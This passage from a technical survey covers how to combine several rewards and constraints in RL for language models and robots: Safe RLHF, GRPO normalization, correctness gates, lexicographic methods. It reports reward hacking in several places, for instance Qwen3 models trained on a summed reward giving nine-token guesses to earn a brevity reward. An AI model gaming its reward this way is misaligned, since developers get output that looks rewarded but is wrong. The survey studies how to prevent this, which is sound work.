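Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use a more familiar kind of constraint. They maximize a helpfulness reward while adjusting a multiplier during training to keep the average score from a separate cost model below a limit. They also trained models with fixed weights instead. Extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and moderate weights improved both, but by less than the adjusted multiplier did.

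*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues for returning to a fixed coefficient, using the exact penalty described earlier, which applies only to average cost above the limit. Its main objection to moving multipliers is the familiar one that their guarantees cover only an average over training. Under its own theorem, the final policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the coefficient is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a coefficient of 100 is enough. The theorem is stated for negative rewards too, but its proof assumes that the best safe policy has a reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, the same argument needs a coefficient twice as large.

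This theorem applies to the best policy under the penalty, but training may not find that policy. The developers chose a moderate coefficient by trying several. Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, the model won 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

The new system also had a new cost model, which may explain much of this improvement. The Safe RLHF cost model learned partly from comparisons of which response was more harmful. Even when both responses are harmless, such a comparison pushes one towards the unsafe end of the scale. The new cost model learned from 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, the old cost model classed 94 as safe. The new one classed 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those. Limiting the old score was therefore a poor way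 to limit harm, whichever method enforced the limit. The developers leave separating the effects of the two changes to future work.

One experiment compared a fixed coefficient of 30 with one that varied between 3 and 10. The fixed coefficient kept every response in the safe region but made many of them less helpful. With the varying coefficient, the model still gave many unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Because the fixed coefficient was also at least three times as large, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a coefficient should vary.

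*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) applies its constraints to individual responses. Several "judges", some simple rules and others language models, check each response for violations. In one version of the method, a response that fails a check gets no credit for its reward model score, however high. This is effectively a gate, and it prevents very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, as they can when a constraint applies to an average.

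### What normalization does to a weight

As in the earlier examples, GRPO's normalization can cancel a guard's weight when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question and all are wrong, but one is short and earns a brevity reward of $w$. The mean reward is $w/8$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\left[\left(\frac{7w}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\frac{w}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}\,w}{8}$$

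The short response therefore has an advantage of

$$\frac{7w/8}{\sqrt{7}\,w/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

and each of the others has −0.38, whatever the value of $w$.

The weight does matter if one of the eight answers is correct. Suppose a correct long answer earns 0.9, a wrong short one earns 0.1 and the other six earn nothing. Their advantages are 2.63, −0.08 and −0.42 respectively, so training now slightly discourages the wrong short answer. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it solves the question half the time, only 0.4% do. Keeping the weight small is therefore safe on easy questions but may not help on hard ones, where most groups have no correct answer.

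Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, describe a related loss of information. Because GRPO adds the rewards before it normalizes them, a response paired with one that earns nothing gets +1 whether it earns one reward or two. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. Before that rescaling, earning one reward gives an advantage of 1 and earning both gives 2. The weights also apply after normalization, so the short response in the group of eight would get $w\sqrt{7}$ instead of $\sqrt{7}$, and lowering the weight now has the intended effect.

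Separate normalization doesn't determine which reward matters more, though. Suppose two responses are correct but long and a third is wrong but short. Each earns a total reward of 1, so ordinary GRPO gives them all zero advantage. Under GDPO, the correctness advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the brevity advantages are the opposite, so they cancel if the two rewards have equal weights. The paper gives this pattern as a case where GDPO would produce nonzero advantages, but GDPO helps here only if the developers have given correctness a larger weight.

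Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, with one reward for choosing the right tools and inputs and another for format. Across five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing the division by the standard deviation would also stop a weight from cancelling, but in this test it gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted responses.

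### Lower weights or a condition on correctness

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a smaller weight on the length reward could make a model prioritise correctness over brevity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. In half of the runs, a response could earn the length reward only if it was also correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and the share of responses over 4,000 tokens. The starting model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

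| Length weight | GRPO, summed | GDPO, summed | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

In the summed runs, halving the length reward's weight barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In separate runs with equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a full length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. With the gate, each reduction in the weight made long responses more common, so developers could use it to adjust the trade-off between length and correctness.

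The gate also made the length guard much weaker, which complicates comparing it with the plain sum. With GRPO, the gated reward at a weight of 1 and the plain sum at 0.25 both reached 53.3% accuracy, but the sum produced far fewer overlong responses. The strongest evidence for the gate is the GDPO run at a weight of 1, which beat the starting model's accuracy and exceeded the length limit only 12.3% of the time.

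On coding problems, the researchers kept the gated length reward and added a third reward for programs that ran without errors. With GDPO, the added reward cut the error rate on the CodeContests test from 13.2% to 2.5% and left the pass rate almost unchanged. On the Taco test, the error rate fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

None of the maths runs collapsed completely, even with equal weights. The starting model could already solve most of the test problems, and 4,000 tokens left plenty of room for reasoning. A lower token limit and a weaker starting model would be a harder test.

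### A model of one hard reward and one easy one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied such a case in theory and then in trained models. Their theory concerns a single prompt with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The main reward might be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The policy chooses among three approaches. One never earns either reward, and the table gives the chances of earning them with the other two.

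| Approach | Both rewards | Main only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the auxiliary reward | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Favours the main reward | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is how often an honest attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both. The model can always be brief, but it sometimes fails when it tries to be correct.

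Let $f(m, a)$ be the combined reward for a main reward of $m$ and an auxiliary reward of $a$. A symmetric rule gives the same credit for either reward alone, so $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. The auxiliary approach then earns more on average, by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. For example, take a simple sum with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The auxiliary approach earns 1.10 and the main approach earns 1.01, although they are correct 10% and 91% of the time. A small difference in reward hides a very large difference in quality.

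Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the auxiliary approach from any starting policy, if each update equals its average over random samples. Convergence can be slow. In one simulation with the values above, the policy started at 45% on the main approach and 5% on the auxiliary one. It first moved towards the main approach, so a developer who stopped early would have seen only improvement. It then took 10,235 updates to reach 99% on the auxiliary approach.

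The theorem is not very surprising, because a symmetric rule values a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one, which makes guessing the best policy under that reward. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to aggregation, since neither reward is faulty on its own. The combined reward is still misspecified, because few developers would knowingly accept that trade.

Lowering the auxiliary weight may not be enough under GRPO, because the weight cancels in groups without a correct answer. If training simply maximized expected reward, it would favor the main approach whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main weight was below $\rho$. In GRPO simulations where no response could earn both rewards, an auxiliary weight one thousandth the size of the main one was still too large when honest attempts succeeded 20% of the time or less. Real training sets mix easy and hard questions,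 so one weight may not be safe for every question.

Li and colleagues propose a gate instead. With $R$ for correctness, $s$ for brevity and $b$ for the size of the bonus, the reward is

$$r = R \, \frac{1 + b\,s}{1 + b}$$

With $b = 1$, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one 0.5, and any wrong answer 0. With this reward, GRPO provably converges to the main approach for every positive $b$, as long as $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$. The proof holds only if the developers gate on the right reward.

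They choose that reward automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the model least from its starting behaviour, measured by KL divergence per token. In the 4-billion-parameter model described below, training on brevity alone moved the model about four times as far as training on correctness alone. Developers usually know which reward is the main one, but they could also use the test to spot a proposed guard that is easy to exploit, though a small change doesn't show that a reward is sound.

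### What happened to Qwen3-4B

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with groups of eight responses and a 512-token limit. The brevity reward was 1 for responses under 200 tokens. Separate runs replaced it with a deliberately faulty reward for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of new questions for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

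| Rule | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Separate normalization, equal weights | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Credit only for earning both | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
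| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

Under the brevity reward, every rule except the gate led to nine-token answers with no working. In one example, the smaller model had to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The version trained on correctness worked it out in 205 tokens and answered 4, while the version trained on the sum wrote only that the answer was 1.

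The weighting of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in one case. With the reward for negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, and gave hardly any more negative answers. With the same weighting, the smaller model's pass@4 fell to 0.040. Li and colleagues tried five auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but all five runs ended with nearly 100% negative answers. Li and colleagues don't explain why the larger model didn't collapse. It may have learned to solve problems quickly enough that few groups lacked a correct answer by the time it discovered the exploit.

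The separate normalization in the table comes from MO-GRPO, an earlier method that resembles GDPO but doesn't rescale across the batch. Li and colleagues tested it only with equal weights, so separate normalization might still work with a small brevity weight. They also added a KL penalty to the equal sum, but the collapse still occurred with a coefficient of 0.01, and the model learned almost nothing with a coefficient of 1.

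Giving credit only for responses that are both correct and short is also a gate, but it denies long responses any reward for correctness. Under this rule, the model learned to guess even though wrong short answers earned nothing, because correct long solutions also earned nothing and a guess was right about a fifth of the time. The successful gate still rewarded correct long answers, so the model could learn to solve problems before it learned to shorten its solutions.

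Even the successful gate lowered accuracy on a single attempt, from 50.3% with correctness alone to 43.8%, while making responses 44% shorter. About 71% of responses were short, and more than half of those were wrong. The gate stops short wrong answers from earning any reward, but a model that learns to shorten its correct solutions will probably shorten its failed attempts too. The size of the bonus mattered little. On the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as $b$ rose from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

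The pattern was similar on programming tasks with a reward for fast code. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.459 before training, 0.350 with the equal sum, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.595 with the gate. The gate also produced slightly faster programs than correctness alone.

With the reward for negative answers, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the equal sum stayed close to the correctness-only run for most of training, then its accuracy collapsed to 4.4%. A larger model can therefore look safe for a long time before it starts exploiting the reward.

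### Why the constraint worked in one study and failed in the other

Li and colleagues based their constraint on the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every important respect.

| | GPT-2 dialogue | Qwen3-4B maths, brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Stay close to the starting model | Answer correctly |
| Constraint, best or only version | Each reward exactly at its proxy point | At least half of responses short |
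| Source of the threshold | Ten preliminary runs and a separate evaluation score | Fixed in advance |
| Range of the multiplier | −1 to 1 | 0 or more |
| Algorithm | PPO, with a separate advantage for each reward | GRPO, applied to the combined reward |

The brevity threshold was achievable. The gated model gave short answers 71% of the time and correct answers 44% of the time, so it satisfied the constraint with more than twice the accuracy of the Lagrangian run, which failed to find such a policy. The constraint on negative answers set the same threshold of half, but only about 5% of the correct answers were negative, so any model that satisfied it would have had to get at least 45% of the questions wrong.

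Li and colleagues also constrained the auxiliary reward and set no minimum for correctness. Once more than half of the responses were short, the multiplier began to fall, and it reached zero within about 20 steps. The model then trained on correctness alone. The same reward had taken the starting model to 0.634, but this model never recovered, most likely because it had stopped writing solutions. If all eight responses are nine-token guesses, a correctness reward can only favour the lucky ones. An exact target of one half would have made the multiplier negative at that point and rewarded longer answers. A minimum for accuracy would have protected correctness more directly. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they reduced their brevity bonus after a drop in accuracy.

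GRPO probably made the problem worse. Moskovitz and colleagues computed an advantage for each reward before applying the multipliers, so a smaller multiplier had a weaker effect on training. In the GRPO runs, the multiplier cancelled out in any group without a correct answer, just as a fixed weight does. In those groups, a multiplier of 0.01 had the same effect as one of 0.5, and only a multiplier of zero had no effect. Such groups must have been common at first, because Qwen3-4B started with about 5% accuracy and the token limit probably cut off most of its responses.

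Results on two Llama models support this explanation. The models could already solve 50% to 55% of their training questions, and the constraint did about as well as the gate. With a brevity reward, the same Lagrangian method kept accuracy above 60%, while the gate gave 66% on one model and 63% on the other. Rewarding correctness alone gave 77%.

The studies also differed in how they used the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues used the evaluation score to decide how far each reward should rise. Li and colleagues had a reliable check for correct answers but did not use it in their constraint. Developers with a similar check can set a minimum accuracy directly, without first finding a proxy point. Developers who rely on a learned reward model need new human ratings to find where its score stops being useful.

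## Constraints and lexicographic orderings in simulated control and robots

Reward functions in robotics routinely include a long list of penalties. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical twelve-term reward for Raibo, a four-legged robot. One term rewards moving at the velocity the operator requests. Five penalize strain or danger to the hardware: high joint torque, velocity and acceleration, jerky commands, and contact between the ground and anything but the feet. The other six shape the gait, for example by penalizing feet that slip. Tuning such a list often takes several months.

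Robots are useful for comparing ways to combine these terms because a simulator measures torque and slipping directly, and developers can see whether the robot climbed the stairs.

### Three rewards and eleven constraints

Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for velocity, torque and smooth commands, and turned the rest of their requirements into eleven constraints. Six limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, and most of these set the limit at 2.5% of the time. The other five limit an average, such as the average speed at which feet slide along the ground.

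To enforce these limits, they maximized

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_k(\pi)\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_k$ the expected total of cost $k$, $d_k$ its limit, and $t$ a fixed setting. Reducing cost $k$ is worth $1/\big(t(d_k - J_k)\big)$ per unit, which is very little far below the limit and a great deal close to it. The logarithm doesn't exist for a policy that is over the limit, as most untrained policies are. The algorithm therefore relaxes the limit when necessary, keeping it at least $\alpha d_k$ above the current cost.

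The weight on a cost therefore never exceeds $1/(t \alpha d_k)$ at the start of an update. Like the coefficient of an exact penalty, this maximum can be too low. Kim and colleagues normally set $t$ to 100 and $\alpha$ to 0.02. When they raised either one tenfold, which cuts the maximum weight to a tenth, the robot's unwanted body movement averaged about 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

With the normal settings, seven simulated robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg met all their limits. Doubling Raibo's reward for low torque or for smoothness did not make it violate any limits. Between robots, the developers retuned only the reward coefficient for torque. They also adjusted several limits, but these have physical units, so an engineer can decide that a small robot should lift its feet 5 cm without first training it to see the result, as they would need to do to interpret a coefficient of 0.03.

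The policies also worked on two real robots, on slippery hills, stairs and piles of leaves. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the measured violation rates for joint angle, velocity and torque were 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, all well under 2.5%. The robot's sensors could not directly measure violations of the other constraints.

On Raibo, the policy trained with the twelve-term reward followed velocity commands more accurately than the constrained policy, with an error of 0.36 against 0.50. Most of that gap came from a different formula for the velocity reward. When Kim and colleagues gave the constrained policy the same formula, its error fell to 0.37. Constraints had a clearer advantage when the researchers applied both training methods, without retuning, to Anymal C, a robot about twice as heavy. The twelve-term policy followed commands badly and drifted into an odd posture, because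 the posture penalty was now too small compared with the other terms. The constrained policy kept its style and lost much less accuracy. The comparison somewhat favored it, because its joint limits came from Anymal C's specification, while the twelve-term reward's coefficients contained no information about the new robot.

Kim and colleagues also demonstrated the engineering process on a simpler task. They started with rewards for velocity and low torque, then dealt with body contact, slipping and the wrong gait in turn.

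| Stage | Velocity reward | Body contact | Slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards only | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, after nine trials | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraints, after three trials | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Each new guard affected the others, whether the guards were penalties or constraints. A penalty of 100 on body contact nearly doubled slipping, to 2.10 m/s, and the final gait penalty raised slipping from 0.09 to 0.12. The gait constraint also raised it, from 0.05 to 0.09, but the earlier constraint still kept it below 0.1. The engineer needed nine trials, usually changing the weights in steps of a hundred, and a luckier or more experienced engineer might have needed fewer.

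### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", used something closer to a gate. They trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. Breaking one of them reduces all the reward the robot can still earn, by a fraction

$$\delta = \max_k \; p_k \, \min\!\left(\frac{c_k}{c_k^{\max}}, \, 1\right)$$

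where $c_k$ is the size of the violation (zero if there is none), $c_k^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent ones, and $p_k$ sets how severe the loss can be. Since the formula takes a maximum instead of a sum, a robot that breaks five limits loses no more than one that breaks only the worst of them. This keeps a long list of guards from overwhelming the task, although a minor violation costs nothing extra while a worse one continues.

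For most constraints, $p_k$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At the start of training, a robot with the largest possible violation for ten steps in a row would keep 60% of its later reward, compared with 6% at the end of training. For collisions and hard footfalls, $p_k$ was 1 throughout.

When Chane-Sane and colleagues tried stricter versions, either setting every $p_k$ to 1 or ending the reward at any violation, the robot earned no reward. An untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it probably never received enough reward to learn from. *Search-P1* had a similar problem when it gave zero reward to every badly formatted response.

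On flat ground in simulation, the gradual version earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version of P3O, the exact-penalty method described earlier, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. The researchers reproduced P3O themselves and had to turn two of its constraints into rewards because it struggled to converge with them as constraints.

They then tested the real robot on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with 160 attempts for each version. The style constraints, which include keeping the body nearly level, normally applied only on flat ground.

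| Version | Sideways stairs | Platform | All obstacles | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style constraints everywhere | 40.0% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| Style on flat ground, velocity as a reward | 42.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Style on flat ground, velocity as a constraint | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

A robot has to tilt to climb the platform, so a rule against tilting, though sensible on flat ground, ruled out the right behaviour. Applying the rule everywhere also made torque violations more common. A guard on text can also penalise correct output, as a repetition penalty does with a song's chorus. Limiting where the guard applies may work better than lowering its weight.

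Choosing whether to make velocity a reward or a constraint involved another trade-off. When velocity was a reward, the robot often didn't walk onto the stairs sideways, so it stayed within its limits but failed the task. Making velocity a constraint doubled its success there but increased its time over the torque limit.

### Searching for weights in a video game

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied video game characters at Ubisoft. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried a weighted sum of the main reward and the penalties, testing seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

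With only the marker requirement, every weight met the target and many performed well. Adding the lava requirement left two good combinations out of 49, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer grid might have included some that did, but each extra penalty multiplies the number of runs by seven, and these were small models in a simple game.

They instead gave each requirement a cost of 1 when the character breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then how often the character breaks the requirement, so the designer can write "at most 1%" without a preliminary run to learn what values are normal. They used Lagrange multipliers to find the weights.

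This worked for each requirement alone, but there were two problems. One was that a multiplier keeps growing for as long as its constraint is unmet. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, for 7.5 million steps before replacing the requirement with a feasible one. The multiplier grew until training broke down, and performance collapsed. They fixed this by making the weights share a fixed total:

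$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Training adjusts each $z_k$ in place of the multiplier itself, $a_0$ is a constant, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight left for the main reward.

The fix makes the other problem worse, because several unmet constraints can together take up nearly all the weight. With $a_0 = 0$ and five constraints at $z_k = 2$, for example, the main reward keeps less than 3% of it. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints together, the character met them all but never learned to reach the goal.

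They solved this by adding a constraint that the character must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the success rate is too low, this constraint's multiplier grows, and whenever the multiplier exceeds $\lambda_0$, it becomes the weight on the main reward. The character then learned to reach the goal first and met the other requirements later. The method also worked with four behavioural constraints in a larger game world with buildings and uneven ground, although training took up to 50 million steps. The brevity constraint that failed on Qwen3-4B was not paired with a minimum success rate.

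OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated control tasks for comparing constrained methods. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to test several such methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Roy and colleagues cite this paper among several that found Lagrangian methods can reach good policies within their limits by the end of training. Kim and colleagues avoided Lagrangian methods because they can be unstable and sensitive to their settings, as did Chane-Sane and colleagues. These judgments are compatible because a method can be hard to train and still end with a good policy.

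### Learning a strict order

A constraint needs a threshold, and developers may not know what level is achievable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that need only a ranking of the rewards.

The simpler kind estimates the future total of each reward for every state and action. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. It filters those actions the same way on the second reward, and so on down the list. It then picks at random from the remaining actions.

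Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the algorithm keeps trying all of them, and $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. They presumably mean the smallest difference above zero, because the literal condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second reward would never matter. They acknowledge that developers can't generally know this difference in advance.

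For larger tolerances, the guarantee is weaker. The final policy's total on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 at each step can therefore lower the total by as much as 1.

Noise in the estimates makes the tolerance hard to choose. Suppose two actions are equally good on the first reward, and the algorithm's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.01, both actions remain after the first comparison only 11% of the time. Otherwise, the errors determine which action is chosen, and the second reward has no effect. A tolerance of 0.1 raises the figure to 84%, but an action that is truly worse by 0.1 then remains half the time, and losses of up to 0.1 per step can total 10 over 100 steps.

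The other kind of algorithm works with neural network policies and existing methods such as PPO. It maximizes the first reward, records the level $k_1$ it reaches, and then maximizes the second reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first above $k_1 - \tau$. This turns a lexicographic ordering into a chain of constraints whose thresholds come from training. The algorithm runs all the stages together at different speeds so that it doesn't have to wait for each one to finish, and each update is again a weighted sum. The convergence proof requires each reward's learning rate to become negligible compared with that of the reward ranked above it, which suggests that training would be slow with many rewards. In tests on small random problems, however, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

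### When the top criterion is never fully satisfied

Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained methods on three tasks, with ten runs each. Their algorithms ranked low cost first and reward second.

In a version of the pole-balancing task, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the methods that learned to be safe. Their policy-based algorithms reduced cost more aggressively and earned less. In a grid with unsafe squares, the policy-based algorithms earned the most reward, at about the same level of safety as two of the constrained methods. The value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. A random push moved the agent on one step in ten, so almost every useful route carried some risk, and the algorithm may have given up the task to avoid a small chance of harm.

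The third task was to drive a car through a busy junction. Every method collided about as often as a car driven at random, but several learned to reach the destination more often. One of the lexicographic algorithms was among the best at this. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an algorithm that can't improve the first criterion moves on to the second.

That may be acceptable for a guard against padding, but it is alarming for collisions, because a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. A constraint fails in the opposite way. In Roy and colleagues' test, the impossible requirement dominated training and destroyed performance, which is worse for the task but much easier to notice.

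### Forbidding actions instead of weighing them

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* that the policy-based algorithms still trade the priorities off against each other during training. Their method first learns the highest-priority task and identifies which actions are nearly optimal for it in each state. It then learns the next task using only those actions.

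Suppose a robot can turn left, go straight or turn right. The figures are invented.

| Action | Value for avoiding obstacles | Value for reaching the target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Straight | 9.8 | 3 | 12.8 |
| Right | 4 | 50 | 54 |

Adding the values for the two tasks favors going right, because the second task's values happen to be larger. With a tolerance of 0.5 on the first task, the method forbids going right, however high its value for reaching the target. It then chooses between the other two actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is an action's value for reaching the target, so it goes straight 88% of the time. The method is deliberately somewhat random, because learning many good actions for one task leaves more choice for the next.

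Rietz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing a single reward in which a forbidden action scores minus infinity. Minus infinity is not a real number, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem that strict priorities violate continuity. They prove that the method converges when it can store a separate value for every state and action, and report that it kept to the priorities in simulated robot tasks, while other approaches traded them off.

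The method still depends on accurate estimates. If it estimated the first-task value of going straight as 9.4 instead of 9.8, that action would fall outside the tolerance and be excluded, however high its second-task value. In a weighted sum, an error of 0.4 would usually change the comparison between actions only slightly.

### A lexicographic method with thresholds

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to offline training, in which the system learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Training alternates between reducing a safety cost and raising the reward. The reward phase includes a Lagrange multiplier that grows when the cost exceeds a threshold.

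Because of that threshold, the method behaves much more like a constraint than a strict ordering. The table compares it with two earlier methods on twelve simulated tasks. It reports costs as fractions of the permitted limit, so anything below 1 is acceptable.

| Method | Five Safety Gymnasium tasks: reward, cost | Seven Bullet Safety Gym tasks: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.01 |
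| LSPC-O | 0.77, 0.15 | 0.54, 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.50 |

All three methods stayed within the cost limit on every task. LexiSafe earned the most reward by using more of the permitted cost. A constraint allows this, but a strict ordering with safety first would rank LexiSafe last of the three.

Yang and colleagues also trained a simulated car with two safety costs, for crashes and speeding. Whichever cost they ranked first fell first, and the car ended up within both limits either way. The order affected training, but the test doesn't show which cost would take priority if the car couldn't meet both limits. They compared this with a weighted sum, keeping the weight on speeding at 1 and trying four weights on crashes, from 10 to 5,000. None gave a satisfactory policy. This search covered one task and was much smaller than Roy and colleagues' 343 runs, although the two results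 are consistent.

### Physical limits and limits on text

The robots' limits often come from the hardware. Solo-12's motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres, and a simulator reports the torque at every step. A developer has no comparable basis for deciding what share of repeated three-token runs is too high, and that share is only a proxy for tedious or looping text. Enforcing a limit on the wrong quantity does little good, as the old Safe RLHF cost model showed. The robotics results therefore transfer better to guards that record a plain fact, such as whether a response hit the length cap or whether its code ran, than to guards on repetition, tone or padding, which are more like Solo-12's style constraints.

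Simulated robots also provide far more data than language models for checking a limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and collected 24 steps from each before every update, or about 98,000 measurements. The effective number is smaller because neighbouring steps are similar, but it is still large. If a language model writes 512 responses per update and 1% of them are truncated, that is about five per update on average, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. A multiplier adjusted after each batch would mostly be reacting to random variation. Averaging over many batches would help, but the multiplier would then respond more slowly when the policy changed.

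Kim and colleagues normalized the advantage for each cost separately before applying its weight, so normalization could not cancel the weights as it can in standard GRPO. Developers who borrow these constraints for GRPO should do the same.

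## Experiments that add one penalty after another

It is harder to check whether a chatbot is good at counselling than whether a robot with eleven constraints still climbs the stairs. Developers who add a penalty for every bad habit they notice in a counselling chatbot may end up with a model that avoids those habits but is no better at counselling. A few recent experiments have added long series of penalties to reward functions and compared the results with a separate measure of quality.

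### Telling a cure from concealment

Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish a patch that cures a problem from one that hides it:

- Recovery on an outside benchmark: a measure of quality that played no part in training should improve. If the penalized behaviour disappears and this measure stays low, something else is still wrong.
- New exploits after each patch: a reward with only a few faults should run out of them, as in the padding and flattery example. A reward that omits something important may keep producing new ones, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes suggests.
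- Transfer to new tasks: a model that has lost the habit of cheating should also cheat less where the penalty never applied.
- Removal of the guard: developers can continue training without the penalty and see whether the behaviour returns.

A penalty doesn't change the main reward, so if the behaviour returns after the penalty is removed, the main reward still favours it. That may be a good reason to keep the penalty, but it also means that the model's good behaviour under the penalty was never evidence that the main reward was sound.

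### Dynalize: penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that automates the cycle of detecting a bad behavior and penalizing it. Dynalize uses two language models in addition to the policy and the reward model.

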